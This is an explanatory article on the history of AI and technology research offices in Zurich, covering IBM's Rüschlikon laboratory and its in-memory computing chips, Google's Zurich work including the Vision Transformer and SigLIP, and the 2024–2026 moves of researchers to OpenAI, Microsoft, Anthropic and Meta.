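# AI research offices in Zurich: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and other foreign technology companies

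## From IBM's laboratory to Google's engineering office, 1956 to 2015

Google, IBM, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research offices in or near Zurich. Google employs about 5,000 people there, according to *Google in Greater Zurich*, a page from Greater Zurich Area, the agency that recruits companies to the region. IBM came first, in 1956, and Google followed in 2004.

ETH Zurich is the Swiss federal institute of technology in Zurich, and EPFL is its sister institute in Lausanne. ETH counts 22 Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein. In 2023 the two institutes launched the Swiss AI Initiative, a national programme for building large AI models. About Switzerland's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) places the initiative at the centre of the country's AI research.

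A research office is a company site whose staff develop or study AI systems. Staff at an engineering office build and maintain products of any kind, and staff at a sales office sell them. A company can have offices in dozens of countries but develop its technology in only one. In January 2004, according to Swissinfo, Google had 21 sales offices worldwide but had so far written its software only in the United States.

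### IBM in Adliswil and Rüschlikon

IBM began looking for a European laboratory in the mid-1950s. Managers had concluded from its new laboratory in San Jose, California, that researchers did well when the New York headquarters funded them from a distance. In 1955 they sent an electrical engineer, Arthur Samuel, to look at London, Amsterdam and Zurich. Sciacca and Rossel's *IBM Research – Zurich, a Success Story* reports that English officials were welcoming, but the site on offer was in suburbs that Samuel called "the most dismal places that I have ever seen". He went on to Switzerland, liked it, and never visited Amsterdam. IBM Research (2013) attributes the choice of Zurich to nearby talent and universities such as ETH. Both explanations can be true, though in the first account the choice owed much to Samuel's dislike of the London site.

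The first director, Ambros Speiser, was a young ETH engineer who had applied to IBM and Remington Rand and heard back only from IBM. By his account, no Swiss company then ran an industrial laboratory separate from its factories, so he had no local model to follow. He rented a wing of a stationery company's building in Adliswil and hired from all over Europe. IBM wanted better computer hardware, but Speiser worried that his team would repeat work already being done inside and outside the company. In 1958, new research managers agreed to switch the laboratory from electronics to solid-state physics.

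The laboratory soon outgrew Adliswil. IBM bought ten acres in the suburb of Rüschlikon for $400,000 and inaugurated the present site in May 1963 (on the 22nd according to IBM Research, on the 23rd according to Sciacca and Rossel). Speiser asked for long horizontal corridors so that people would bump into one another. He also got a cafeteria, although some people were sceptical of its cost.

The turn to physics produced its most visible results almost three decades later. Heinrich Rohrer and Gerd Binnig won the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which images single atoms by passing a very fine tip over a surface and measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap. K. Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz won the 1987 prize for discovering high-temperature superconductivity, in which materials carry current without resistance at temperatures well above the earlier limit.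 In 2017 the laboratory became the first industrial laboratory on the European Physical Society's list of historic sites, according to EPS News' *IBM’s Zurich Laboratory Honoured with Historic Site Distinction* (2017).

None of this was AI research, and little of it was tied to a product plan. Through the 1970s, IBM paid for research out of corporate funds every year. That arrangement ended when the mainframe business faltered and the company nearly failed in the 1990s. To save their laboratory, the Zurich researchers began working on customers' problems, which Sciacca and Rossel describe as unheard of at IBM until then, and in 2000 they opened a facility for receiving clients. The laboratory has done both basic and commissioned work ever since.

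The IBM laboratory's ties to ETH predate all of its products. Rohrer, Müller and Bednorz came from ETH, and IBM Research says senior researchers have also left the laboratory to teach there. In 2011 IBM and ETH built a $90 million nanotechnology centre in Rüschlikon, with a cleanroom they run jointly. Disney founded its Zurich research laboratory together with ETH, whereas IBM built its own and formed ties with the university afterwards.

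In March 2026, the laboratory's seventieth year, IBM (2026) announced a ten-year programme with ETH on algorithms for AI and quantum computing. IBM will help create professorships at ETH and pay for joint projects in optimisation, differential equations, linear algebra and the modelling of complex systems. The partners did not say how much money was involved.

The current number of staff at IBM's Rüschlikon laboratory is hard to establish. The laboratory's page on the IBM Research website, *Zurich*, lists three research areas (algorithms and applications, quantum and AI technologies, and security) and more than 45 nationalities, but no headcount. In an older, undated report, the Swissinfo journalist Scott Capper put the staff at around 300, including visiting scientists. If that is still roughly right, the laboratory is a small fraction of the size of Google's Zurich site.

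### Computing inside the memory

The laboratory's AI research on analog in-memory computing shows what physicists and circuit designers bring to the subject. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying a table of stored numbers, called weights, by a list of inputs. An ordinary computer stores the weights in memory and does the arithmetic in a processor, and repeatedly moving the weights between the two takes time and a lot of energy. Analog in-memory computing does the multiplication in the memory itself.

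Each weight is represented by the conductance of a tiny device, which measures how readily the device passes current. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to the conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law). When several devices are joined to one wire, their currents add (Kirchhoff's law). A matrix product consists only of such multiplications and additions.

Take a two-by-two table with weights 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 0.5 in the second, and take 1 and 2 as the inputs. On paper the answers are 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and 3×1 + 0.5×2 = 4. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, scale the weights so that the largest one gets the largest conductance that a memory cell can reliably hold. Suppose that this is 30 microsiemens. The four weights then become 10, 20, 30 and 5 microsiemens. Let the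 inputs be 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the currents on the two output wires are:

- first wire: 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.2 = 1 + 4 = 5 microamperes
- second wire: 30 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 3 + 1 = 4 microamperes

All four multiplications happen at once, without moving any weights. But the result can be less exact than with a digital memory, which would have stored exactly 3. If the 30-microsiemens device drops to 29, the second wire carries 3.9 microamperes, and the answer is wrong by 2.5 per cent.

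IBM's devices are made of phase-change material, which conducts well when crystalline and badly when amorphous. Electrical pulses can set it to states in between, as IBM Research explains, and it keeps its state with the power off. Its conductance drifts down over time, at a slightly different rate in every device. In a real cell, Le Gallo and colleagues use four devices per weight, two for positive values and two for negative ones, and encode an input in the length of a voltage pulse instead of its height.

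Their chip, designed mostly in Rüschlikon and made at IBM's plant in Albany, New York, has 64 cores with 256 by 256 weights each, 4,194,304 in all. Before loading a network, the team trained it with artificial noise on its weights so that it would tolerate imprecise hardware. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small pictures into ten classes, the chip got 92.81 per cent right, against 93.67 per cent for the same network in software. The team reported a peak of 63.1 trillion operations per second and 9.76 trillion per second per watt.

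The speed and accuracy figures come from different modes. The chip can read its memory in one fast pass or in four slower, more precise ones, and the team ran every accuracy experiment with four. In that mode, peak speed falls to 16.1 trillion operations per second and efficiency to 2.48 trillion per watt. Even then, the arithmetic was only about as precise as that of a digital chip with three- to four-bit weights. Data also had to leave the chip between layers of the network. The result is weaker than the best speed and accuracy figures would indicate together, but it is still good, because earlier analog chips had mostly needed retuning for each network and this one did not.

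IBM has since worked on both precision and capacity. In a demonstration at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, its researchers ran a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the same chip to predict the products of chemical reactions. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Rüschlikon, describes a redesigned memory cell. Its phase-change film is about five nanometres thick, and a thin conducting layer alongside the film steadies the reading. An array of ten by eight such devices, far smaller than a full chip, computed with more than five bits of precision. In a variant of the design, a typical device would lose only about 4 per cent of its conductance through drift between the first minute after programming and the seventeenth hour.

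To increase capacity, IBM's Zurich and San Jose laboratories worked with the memory maker Micron on flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, which manufacturers already stack in many layers. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a logic chip onto such a stack and fitted 24 million weights into it. A larger network than the earlier one scored 95.96 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.39 per cent in software. On a harder version with a hundred classes, the gap was more than three percentage points.

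The team gives the density as 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, against 28,000 for the 64-core chip. Using the effective circuit area that the team lists for the older chip, the gain is nearer fifty-fold, which is still large. The figures as given imply a factor of 170 or more because the older one spreads the weights over the whole chip, while the newer one counts only an estimated five square millimetres of working circuits. At the newer density, a billion weights would need roughly 200 square millimetres, about the area of a large processor. The newer chip's efficiency is 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, less than half the older chip's best.

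The main goal is still to run language models on analog chips. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier studies of analog noise used models with one to three billion weights, far fewer than the large models now in use. The chips described above hold millions. Analog chips are still laboratory devices after a decade in which digital AI chips have kept improving.

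The laboratory's most widely used AI work is Docling, a free program that turns PDFs and other documents into structured text that a language model can use, with tables and reading order intact. *Docling Technical Report* (2024), by Livathinos, Auer and colleagues, all at Rüschlikon, describes two specialised AI models inside the program, one for page layout and one for tables. Peter Staar, who leads Docling's technical steering committee, told Nicoud in *Docling’s rise* that the program grew out of years of extracting facts from documents for purposes such as materials research. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software, and now sells a managed version. IBM counts more than 70 million downloads.

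### Google on the Limmat

Urs Hölzle, Google's vice-president of engineering and an ETH graduate, started the company's move to Zurich. He told a Zurich newspaper in January 2004 that many of Europe's best computer specialists did not want to work in the United States, so "we'll come to them in Europe", according to AFP's *Google to expand research and development into Europe* (2004). Google also had European employees in California who wanted to go home.

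Google's *Going out of our way to find the right people* (2004) explained the choice of Zurich by stressing that the city drew Italians, French, Germans and other Europeans and was easy to reach from most of the continent. At an anniversary event covered by Organisator's *Google Switzerland* (2024), Hölzle recalled that four European employees, none of them Swiss, had chosen Zurich for its central location and nearby universities. Google's own explanations do not mention taxes, though one speaker quoted by Swissinfo in 2004 did.

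Zurich was Google's first development site in Europe. The anniversary speakers also called it the first outside the United States, but Google's statements from 2004 contradict this. *Engineering, Operations & IT*, a Google recruiting page from February 2004, advertised jobs in Zurich but called Bangalore, India, "our first full office outside the United States".

The first employee was Tom Hanan, sales manager for Switzerland, who worked from home at the start of 2004 until an engineer joined him, according to Swissinfo's *"Zoogler" revolution gains momentum* (2008). They moved to an office on the Limmatquai, where the staff assembled Ikea furniture and the server room got so hot that its door had to stay open. Google intended the office for engineering from the start. Google (2004) promised applicants the same scope of work and hiring standards as in its other engineering offices, plus the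 special task of making search work as well as possible in each major European language.

Google's Zurich office grew slowly at first and then very fast. Eric Tholomé, one of the site's directors, told Worldcrunch that it had 100 employees when he arrived in 2007. By October 2008 it had more than 400, and had moved that March to a former brewery with room for twice as many. Swissinfo already called it Google's biggest engineering hub outside the United States. INSEAD's *Inside Google Zürich*, an account of an alumni visit in about 2013, put the number of employees at 1,100, and Tholomé gave a figure of 1,300 roughly a year later. In 2015, *Google will stay and expand in Switzerland*, published by the national trade-promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise, reported around 1,500 employees from 75 countries. These figures come from different sources and may not all count the same people,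 but they are consistent with the figure of over 2,000 that Google published in *Zurich calling* in the winter of 2016–17.

Google's Zurich engineers developed Google Calendar entirely in the city, according to Worldcrunch. Zurich was also YouTube's second development centre, after San Bruno, California. Engineers there wrote the cycling and public-transport directions in Google Maps and the priority inbox in Gmail, and worked on search and advertising. Google also bought Endoxon, a mapping company in nearby Lucerne, and used its technology in Maps. Tholomé said the Zurich engineers had built everything, except perhaps the calendar, with colleagues abroad, in teams of 10 to 15 engineers.

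For cycling directions, the Zurich team wrote the basic code and then had to adapt it to each country. Dutch cyclists, for instance, have their own roads with two-way traffic. Colleagues tested the routes locally. Kai Hansen, a product manager who had worked on 23 projects in nine years there, said that having engineers from so many countries in one building made this quicker. The work was product engineering on a very large scale, and Google did not add a dedicated machine-learning research group until June 2016.

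## Google's machine-learning research and the first rival laboratories, 2016 to November 2024

On 16 June 2016 Google announced a research group in Zurich devoted to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Emmanuel Mogenet led it. Meyer (2016), in *Google Has a New Machine Learning Research Group*, lists its three areas:

- machine intelligence, which ranged from speech recognition to the ranking of search results
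- natural language processing and understanding, for uses such as translation and search
- machine perception, such as finding things in photos and recognising handwriting

Mogenet (2016), in *Announcing Google Research, Europe*, gave Europe's technical universities as the main reason for the location and said that researchers in Zurich could also work closely with Google's linguists. The office's engineers had already built the conversation engine for the assistant in Allo, a messaging app, and the engine behind Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

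Google wanted products from the group as well as papers. On an undated team page, Google Research lists handwriting input for 98 languages and a compression method that typically packs data 17 to 25 per cent more densely than the common gzip format. Some of the researchers had been product engineers. Olivier Bousquet joined Google Zurich in 2007 and ran a search team working on language and Knowledge Graph. He moved to research in 2016 and later led the Zurich and Paris teams of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, according to Google Research's *Olivier Bousquet*. In 2018 he and several colleagues compared rival versions of a popular image-generating method and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning. They suspected that improvements could come more from added computation than from new algorithms.

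In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010, and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. Hassabis's message to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), does not mention Zurich. The Brain researchers there seem to have joined the new unit without relocating. Beyer (2024), for example, lists one continuous job at "Google Brain/DeepMind Zürich" from July 2018 in his CV.

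Only the Brain part of Google Research joined DeepMind, so Google's Zurich staff now belonged to different units. The split mattered in 2026, when Google offered Swiss employees severance pay to leave but excluded DeepMind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google offers buyouts to staff in five more countries, Reuters reports*).

### The Vision Transformer

The Zurich researchers became best known for the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which they developed with colleagues in Berlin and Amsterdam. Until 2020 the standard networks for recognising images were convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, each covering a few neighbouring pixels at a time. Its design therefore reflects the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture.

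A transformer makes neither assumption. It takes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and in every layer each vector can draw on all the others. For text, the vectors stand for words or pieces of words. Treating every pixel as a word would cost far too much, since a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them and each layer would have to compare about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, used square patches instead. For a 224 by 224 picture and patches of 16 by 16, the method works as follows:

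1. Cut the picture into patches. There are 224 / 16 = 14 along each side, so 14 × 14 = 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers.
2. Multiply each list of 768 numbers by a learned table of weights. The result is a vector of the length that the transformer works with, which is 768 in the smallest model (by coincidence) and 1,024 in the middle one.
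3. Put one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front. The sequence now has 197 vectors.
4. Add a learned position vector to each of them, because the transformer would otherwise have no information about where a patch came from.
5. Pass the sequence through the transformer, which has 12 layers in the smallest model and 32 in the largest.
6. Read off the final state of the class token, and use it to choose a label such as "dog".

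In step 5, the network computes three further vectors from each patch vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, it multiplies that patch's query by every key and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key, giving one score per patch. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total of the results. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become 7.39 / 9.39, 1 / 9.39 and 1 / 9.39, or about 79, 11 and 11 per cent. The patch's new content is the sum of all the values, weighted by these shares. Each layer runs several such calculations side by side, and a small ordinary network then processes every vector separately.

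The network has to learn almost everything about the layout of images. In a quick test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, removing the position vectors cut accuracy from 64.2 to 61.4 per cent. Supplying each patch's row and column instead of its place in a single sequence made no real difference. The network learned the grid in training even without them, and its position vectors were most alike for patches in the same row or column.

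### Why it needed so many pictures

In the main experiment, the team first trained networks on a large collection of labelled pictures (pre-training) and then adjusted them to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They used three pre-training collections of very different sizes. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that two of the models, both with 16 by 16 patches, labelled correctly.

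| Pre-training collection | Pictures | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one when trained on the smallest collection, a sign that it was memorising its training pictures. Neither was competitive with the best convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone, which Houlsby and Weissenborn (2020), in *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, put at 85.8 per cent. ViT was about level with BiT, a comparable convolutional network, at 14 million pictures and ahead of it at 303 million.

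The team's explanation is that the assumptions built into a convolutional network, such as that neighbouring pixels are related, make up for a lack of data. These assumptions help a network trained on a million pictures, but with 300 million it can learn them from the data, along with patterns that small filters would miss. A second test supports this explanation. It used random subsets of a single collection, JFT, so that only the amount of data changed. A small ViT did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed when trained on 9 million pictures but better when trained on 90 million.

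The largest ViT, with slightly smaller patches and higher-resolution pictures, reached 88.55 per cent on ImageNet. This practically tied the previous record-holder, Noisy Student, which had reached 88.4 or 88.5 depending on the version, while BiT had reached 87.54. ViT needed much less computation. Its pre-training took 2,500 core-days (processor cores multiplied by the days they ran) on Google's own AI chips, against 9,900 for BiT and 12,300 for Noisy Student.

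Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that training schedules and other settings also affect such computing totals, so they ran a controlled comparison. ViT needed between a quarter and a half of the computing that convolutional networks needed to reach the same average accuracy. This result is firmer, but it depends on JFT, a Google dataset that outsiders could not use. The best model pre-trained on the public ImageNet-21k reached 85.30 per cent accuracy.

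The ViT paper has twelve authors and does not list their locations. Other sources place at least five of them in Zurich. Lucas Beyer's CV puts him there from 2018, and a 2023 paper gives Zurich as the address of Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. Trea's patent listings *Neil Houlsby* and *Matthias Johannes Lorenz Minderer* give Zurich as both men's residence and include patents on ViT. A large part of the team was therefore based in Zurich, though it would be an exaggeration to call ViT a Zurich invention.

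### From pictures to pictures and text

Multimodal AI handles several kinds of data together, such as text, images and sound. OpenAI's CLIP had popularised a simple way of connecting images and text. One network turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and training moves the two vectors together if the picture and caption match and apart if they do not. The trained networks can then perform zero-shot classification, which means labelling pictures for which they had no labelled examples, by comparing each picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest.

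*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a language-image pre-training method that measures errors in a new way. All four authors worked in Zurich.

Training proceeds in batches of n pictures with their n captions. Let x be a picture's vector and y a caption's vector, both scaled to length 1, so that their product x·y measures how similar they are. CLIP's method turns each picture's similarities to all n captions into shares with the softmax function, and rewards a high share for the right caption. It then does the same from each caption to all the pictures. SigLIP instead treats each of the n × n combinations as a separate yes-or-no question: does this caption belong to this picture? The loss, which training tries to make small, is

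loss = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ × (t × xᵢ·yⱼ + b) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here z is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and t and b are two numbers that the network learns. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. (The equation printed in the paper has the opposite sign for b. The paper's own pseudocode has it as here, and so does *BiCLIP* (2026), a later paper that builds on the method.)

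If a picture scores 2 with its own caption and −1 with another, softmax gives the right caption a share of 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or 95 per cent. Adding a third caption that also scores 2 reduces that share to 49 per cent, although the original pair is unchanged. With the sigmoid, the original pair has a probability of 88 per cent in both cases, and the third caption only adds its own term to the sum.

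The number b offsets the imbalance between matches and non-matches. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, only one combination in 32,768 is a match, so an untrained network that gave "yes" and "no" equal odds would be wrong about nearly every combination and would start with very large corrections. Zhai and colleagues began with t at 10 and b at −10. Unrelated vectors have a similarity near zero, so the starting score is about −10 and the starting probability of a match is about 0.00005, close to the true rate of 0.00003.

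Because the terms are independent, chips can share the work without any one chip holding the full table of similarities. With 12 pairs on three chips, each chip compares its four pictures with its four captions, then receives four more captions from its neighbour, until it has compared its pictures with all 12 captions. It stores 16 similarities at a time instead of 144. On four of Google's chips, the team could fit batches of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid and 2,048 with softmax.

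The sigmoid also gave clearly better accuracy for batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed as batches grew. The team tested batches of up to a million pairs and found little benefit beyond 32,000, although many researchers had assumed that bigger batches would keep helping.

A SigLIP model trained from scratch reached 73.4 per cent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after five days on 32 chips. The paper also reports 84.5 per cent after two days on four chips, but that model used an image network that Google had already trained, and the two days were spent training only the text side. SigLIP mainly made this kind of training simpler and cheaper, so that groups without hundreds of chips could attempt it.

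SigLIP soon became a component of larger systems. PaliGemma, an open model from 2024 that takes in pictures and text and answers in text, uses a SigLIP network to process the pictures, according to Minderer's home page, *Matthias Minderer*. In February 2025, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues introduced SigLIP's successor in *SigLIP 2*, reporting better results than the original at every model size and much better handling of languages other than English. Beyer and Zhai were co-authors but had left Google by then. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the finer detail in the new model's output to the addition of self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs, and masked prediction, in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture.

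SigLIP 2 was still widely used in late 2026. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine best combinations of an image network and a language model all use a version of it. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends it to video and sound, and notes that nearly all image networks trained this way contain a Vision Transformer.

*Let ViT Speak* (2026) trains an image network to generate captions instead of matching them to images, as the original SigLIP does. Trained on the same two billion examples, the network beat SigLIP on most tests, although the comparison did not include the improvements made in SigLIP 2.

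### Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Luc Van Gool, a professor at ETH, told the Financial Times that Apple's Zurich laboratory grew from its purchases of two local start-ups, the virtual-reality company FaceShift and Fashwell, which worked on image recognition. The newspaper's 2024 report, reprinted by Swissinfo as *Apple targets Google staff to build artificial intelligence team*, calls the laboratory the "Vision Lab". Apple was advertising jobs in generative AI at two Zurich addresses, and a neighbour of one did not know Apple was there.

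The laboratory's research subject seems to have changed, though Apple has said very little about it. AppleInsider's *Apple has poached dozens of Google AI experts for its Zurich lab* recalls that when the site first reported on the laboratory in 2017, people thought it was working on Apple's car, a project Apple has since abandoned. By 2024 its staff were contributing to papers on models that combine text and images, the field Beyer and Zhai work in.

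The Financial Times reviewed hundreds of LinkedIn profiles and found at least 36 specialists who had moved from Google to Apple since 2018. It counted Apple's AI staff worldwide, most of whom work in California and Seattle, and gave no number for Zurich, so AppleInsider's headline overstates the evidence. The report does show that Apple was recruiting heavily from Google while running a laboratory in the city where Google had thousands of engineers.

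Meta and Microsoft also came to Zurich for computer vision. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, hired the team behind Zurich Eye, a start-up with roots at ETH and the University of Zurich, for its Oculus headset division. The team specialised in working out a device's position from its own cameras and motion sensors, which lets a headset work without external trackers. By 2019 Microsoft had a Zurich laboratory for mixed reality and AI under Marc Pollefeys, an ETH professor who had worked on its HoloLens headset. Microsoft also funded joint projects at ETH and at EPFL in Lausanne. By 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia had researchers in Switzerland, including Thomas Müller, lead author on that year's paper introducing Instant NGP, a very fast method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

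### The layoffs of 2023

In January 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would cut 12,000 jobs, about 6 per cent of its workforce. American employees learned at once whether they had lost their jobs. Swiss law required Google to consult its staff first, so employees in Switzerland had to wait until March.

About 250 people walked out of the Zurich office on 15 February, according to Bloomberg's *Hundreds of Google Staff in Zurich Stage Walkout Over Job Cuts* (2023). They wanted talks about alternatives to the cuts, and help for foreign colleagues whose right to live in Switzerland depended on their jobs. The second demand was especially important because the office had recruited from all over the world.

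The staff committee then offered Google a long list of ways to avoid dismissals. According to *Google Zurich*, a statement from syndicom, the trade union that supported the committee, 2,500 employees were willing to work shorter hours, but Google accepted none of the proposals. Swissinfo's *Swiss Google workers stage walkout as job cuts hit Europe* puts the number at more than 2,000 and says they also offered to take lower pay. Both figures are close to half of the office's roughly 5,000 employees.

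Google announced the Swiss layoffs on 14 March, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI sends solidarity to Google Zurich workers walking out against unnecessary layoffs*. More than 200 people lost their jobs, about 4 per cent of the staff, which was a somewhat smaller share than worldwide. The next morning between 400 and 500 employees walked out. The union objected that Alphabet was making billions in profit and had not shown why the cuts were necessary. Google replied that it was matching its jobs to its highest priorities. Five weeks later Google merged Brain with DeepMind.

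## New offices, departures and cuts, December 2024 to December 2026

In December 2024, OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind to open an office in Zurich. The three had worked together for years, first on the Vision Transformer and then on SigLIP. OpenAI wanted the office to begin with multimodal research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*.

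OpenAI already had European offices in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels. At the time, heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* reported that these offices did less work on new technology than the Zurich office apparently would, and that it was unclear which part of OpenAI's development would move to Switzerland. The Zurich office's three founders were all senior researchers. Beyer and Kolesnikov had been staff research scientists at DeepMind, and Zhai was a grade above them.

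### Microsoft and Anthropic, February 2025

Two months later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now ran Microsoft's AI division, announced three more hires from DeepMind for a new Zurich office. *Microsoft’s AI boss just raided Google* (Dyos, 2025) describes their work. Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos had built Audio Overviews, a Google feature that turns documents into a podcast-like conversation. They had also worked on Astra, a DeepMind assistant that answers questions about live video and sound. The third, Matthias Minderer, said he would work on vision, which covers images and video.

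Suleyman called the Zurich team "an important hub" alongside the one in London. A person close to the hires told the Financial Times that Suleyman needed the recruits to add AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had run a mixed-reality laboratory in Zurich since at least 2019, but the new office belonged to Suleyman's division.

Anthropic opened its Zurich office in the same month and confirmed the opening to Euronews, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025). Neil Houlsby, another DeepMind researcher, became its head and still held the post in November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026).

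An advertisement on The Rundown AI's job board, apparently from Anthropic, is for researchers and engineers to join a growing team in Zurich that works on pre-training, the first stage of making a language model. The team works mainly on getting language models to handle material other than text. Its tasks include model architecture, data processing and the optimisers that adjust a model's weights during training. The advertisement mentions "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems", but the job is to build models, and the advertisement is not evidence of a separate safety group in Zurich.

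By the end of February, seven DeepMind researchers had gone to rival offices in Zurich. Five of them (Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai, Houlsby and Minderer) co-wrote the Vision Transformer paper, which has twelve authors, and all five left Google within about three months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices both began with people from this group. Microsoft's also drew on audio research, where Tagliasacchi and Borsos had worked.

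### Meta hires OpenAI's founders

The three founders of OpenAI's Zurich office stayed for about six months. In June 2025 Meta hired them for its new team, which was trying to build superintelligence, or AI smarter than humans. Meta's latest model had been a disappointment, and it had just invested $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead the team. OpenAI confirmed that the three had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

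Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. After news of the Zurich departures came out, many people assumed that the three had received such sums. Beyer replied on X on 26 June, "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that’s fake news", according to ITC.ua.

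The two statements can both be true. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had not been talking specifically about these three, and the Wall Street Journal also reported that Meta had offered some researchers $100 million. Beyer denied only a signing bonus of that size and did not disclose what Meta would pay. Still, $100 million would have been extraordinary even at Meta, whose best-paid executive received $25.5 million in 2024, according to *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (Gerut, 2025). Another user on X suspected that Altman had mentioned the figure to make anyone Meta approached feel underpaid. Beyer agreed and called it "a brilliant move".

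Beyer also said he would remain in Zurich. He had worked for Google, OpenAI and Meta within about seven months without leaving the city. It is unclear where Kolesnikov and Zhai were based when they joined Meta, or whether all three are still with the company in December 2026.

### What became of OpenAI's office

OpenAI still recruits in Zurich, but for a different kind of work. In August 2026 it was advertising 750 jobs worldwide. Two were specifically in Zurich, for a forward deployed engineer and a technical deployment lead. The engineer works with large customers to find out what they need, then designs and builds a system around OpenAI's models and puts it into daily use. According to the Zurich advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, OpenAI measures success by whether customers adopt the system and whether it changes how they work. OpenAI was also recruiting for both roles in Dublin,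 London, Madrid, Paris and Stockholm.

Five of the 750 job titles referred to multimodal AI, which OpenAI had opened the Zurich office to work on. All five were in San Francisco. Every job for a researcher, research scientist or research engineer was also there, except one in London.

The vacancies make it unlikely that OpenAI was rebuilding a large multimodal team in Zurich that summer, but they are not conclusive. They cover only new hiring, so OpenAI may still employ researchers in Zurich whom it hired earlier. Many of the other jobs were open in two or more cities, which could have included Zurich. The number of people in the office and the name of whoever took over from the founders are not public.

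OpenAI has been much more open about London and Dublin. In February 2026 it chose London as its largest research centre outside the United States, starting from a team of about 30 researchers. *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the researchers there will work on its frontier models. OpenAI did not say how many it would hire. In April it leased 88,500 square feet (about 8,200 square metres) for its first permanent London office, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Signals UK Hiring Boom with New London HQ* (2026).

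The London building should open in 2027 with room for more than 500 people, compared with about 200 employees in the city in April 2026. *OpenAI Has 712 Open Roles*, a post by Hugo on a recruitment blog, gives these figures and notes that nearly all the new jobs in London and Delhi were unrelated to research. The August vacancies fit that description. Only one of about 20 jobs specifically in London was for a researcher, although a few others were for engineers who support model training.

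Dublin is OpenAI's headquarters for the European Union. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company employed more than 120 people in Ireland in October 2026 and had announced 450 further jobs since July, mostly for engineers who work with customers and for sales and support staff. The new "applied AI lab" in Dublin will help customers build on existing models and will not do research. OpenAI is growing quickly in Europe, but its research there is now concentrated in London, and its recent hiring in Zurich looks more like its hiring in Dublin.

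### New premises for Meta, Apple and Anthropic

Other companies were taking more space in Zurich. Inside IT reported in July 2025 that Meta was moving into an office near those of Google and Amazon's cloud business, and in October 2026 that Apple was taking a large office in the city. It is unclear how much of either office is for AI researchers. Meta's move became public three weeks after it hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, but the two may be unrelated, because arranging a lease usually takes longer than that.

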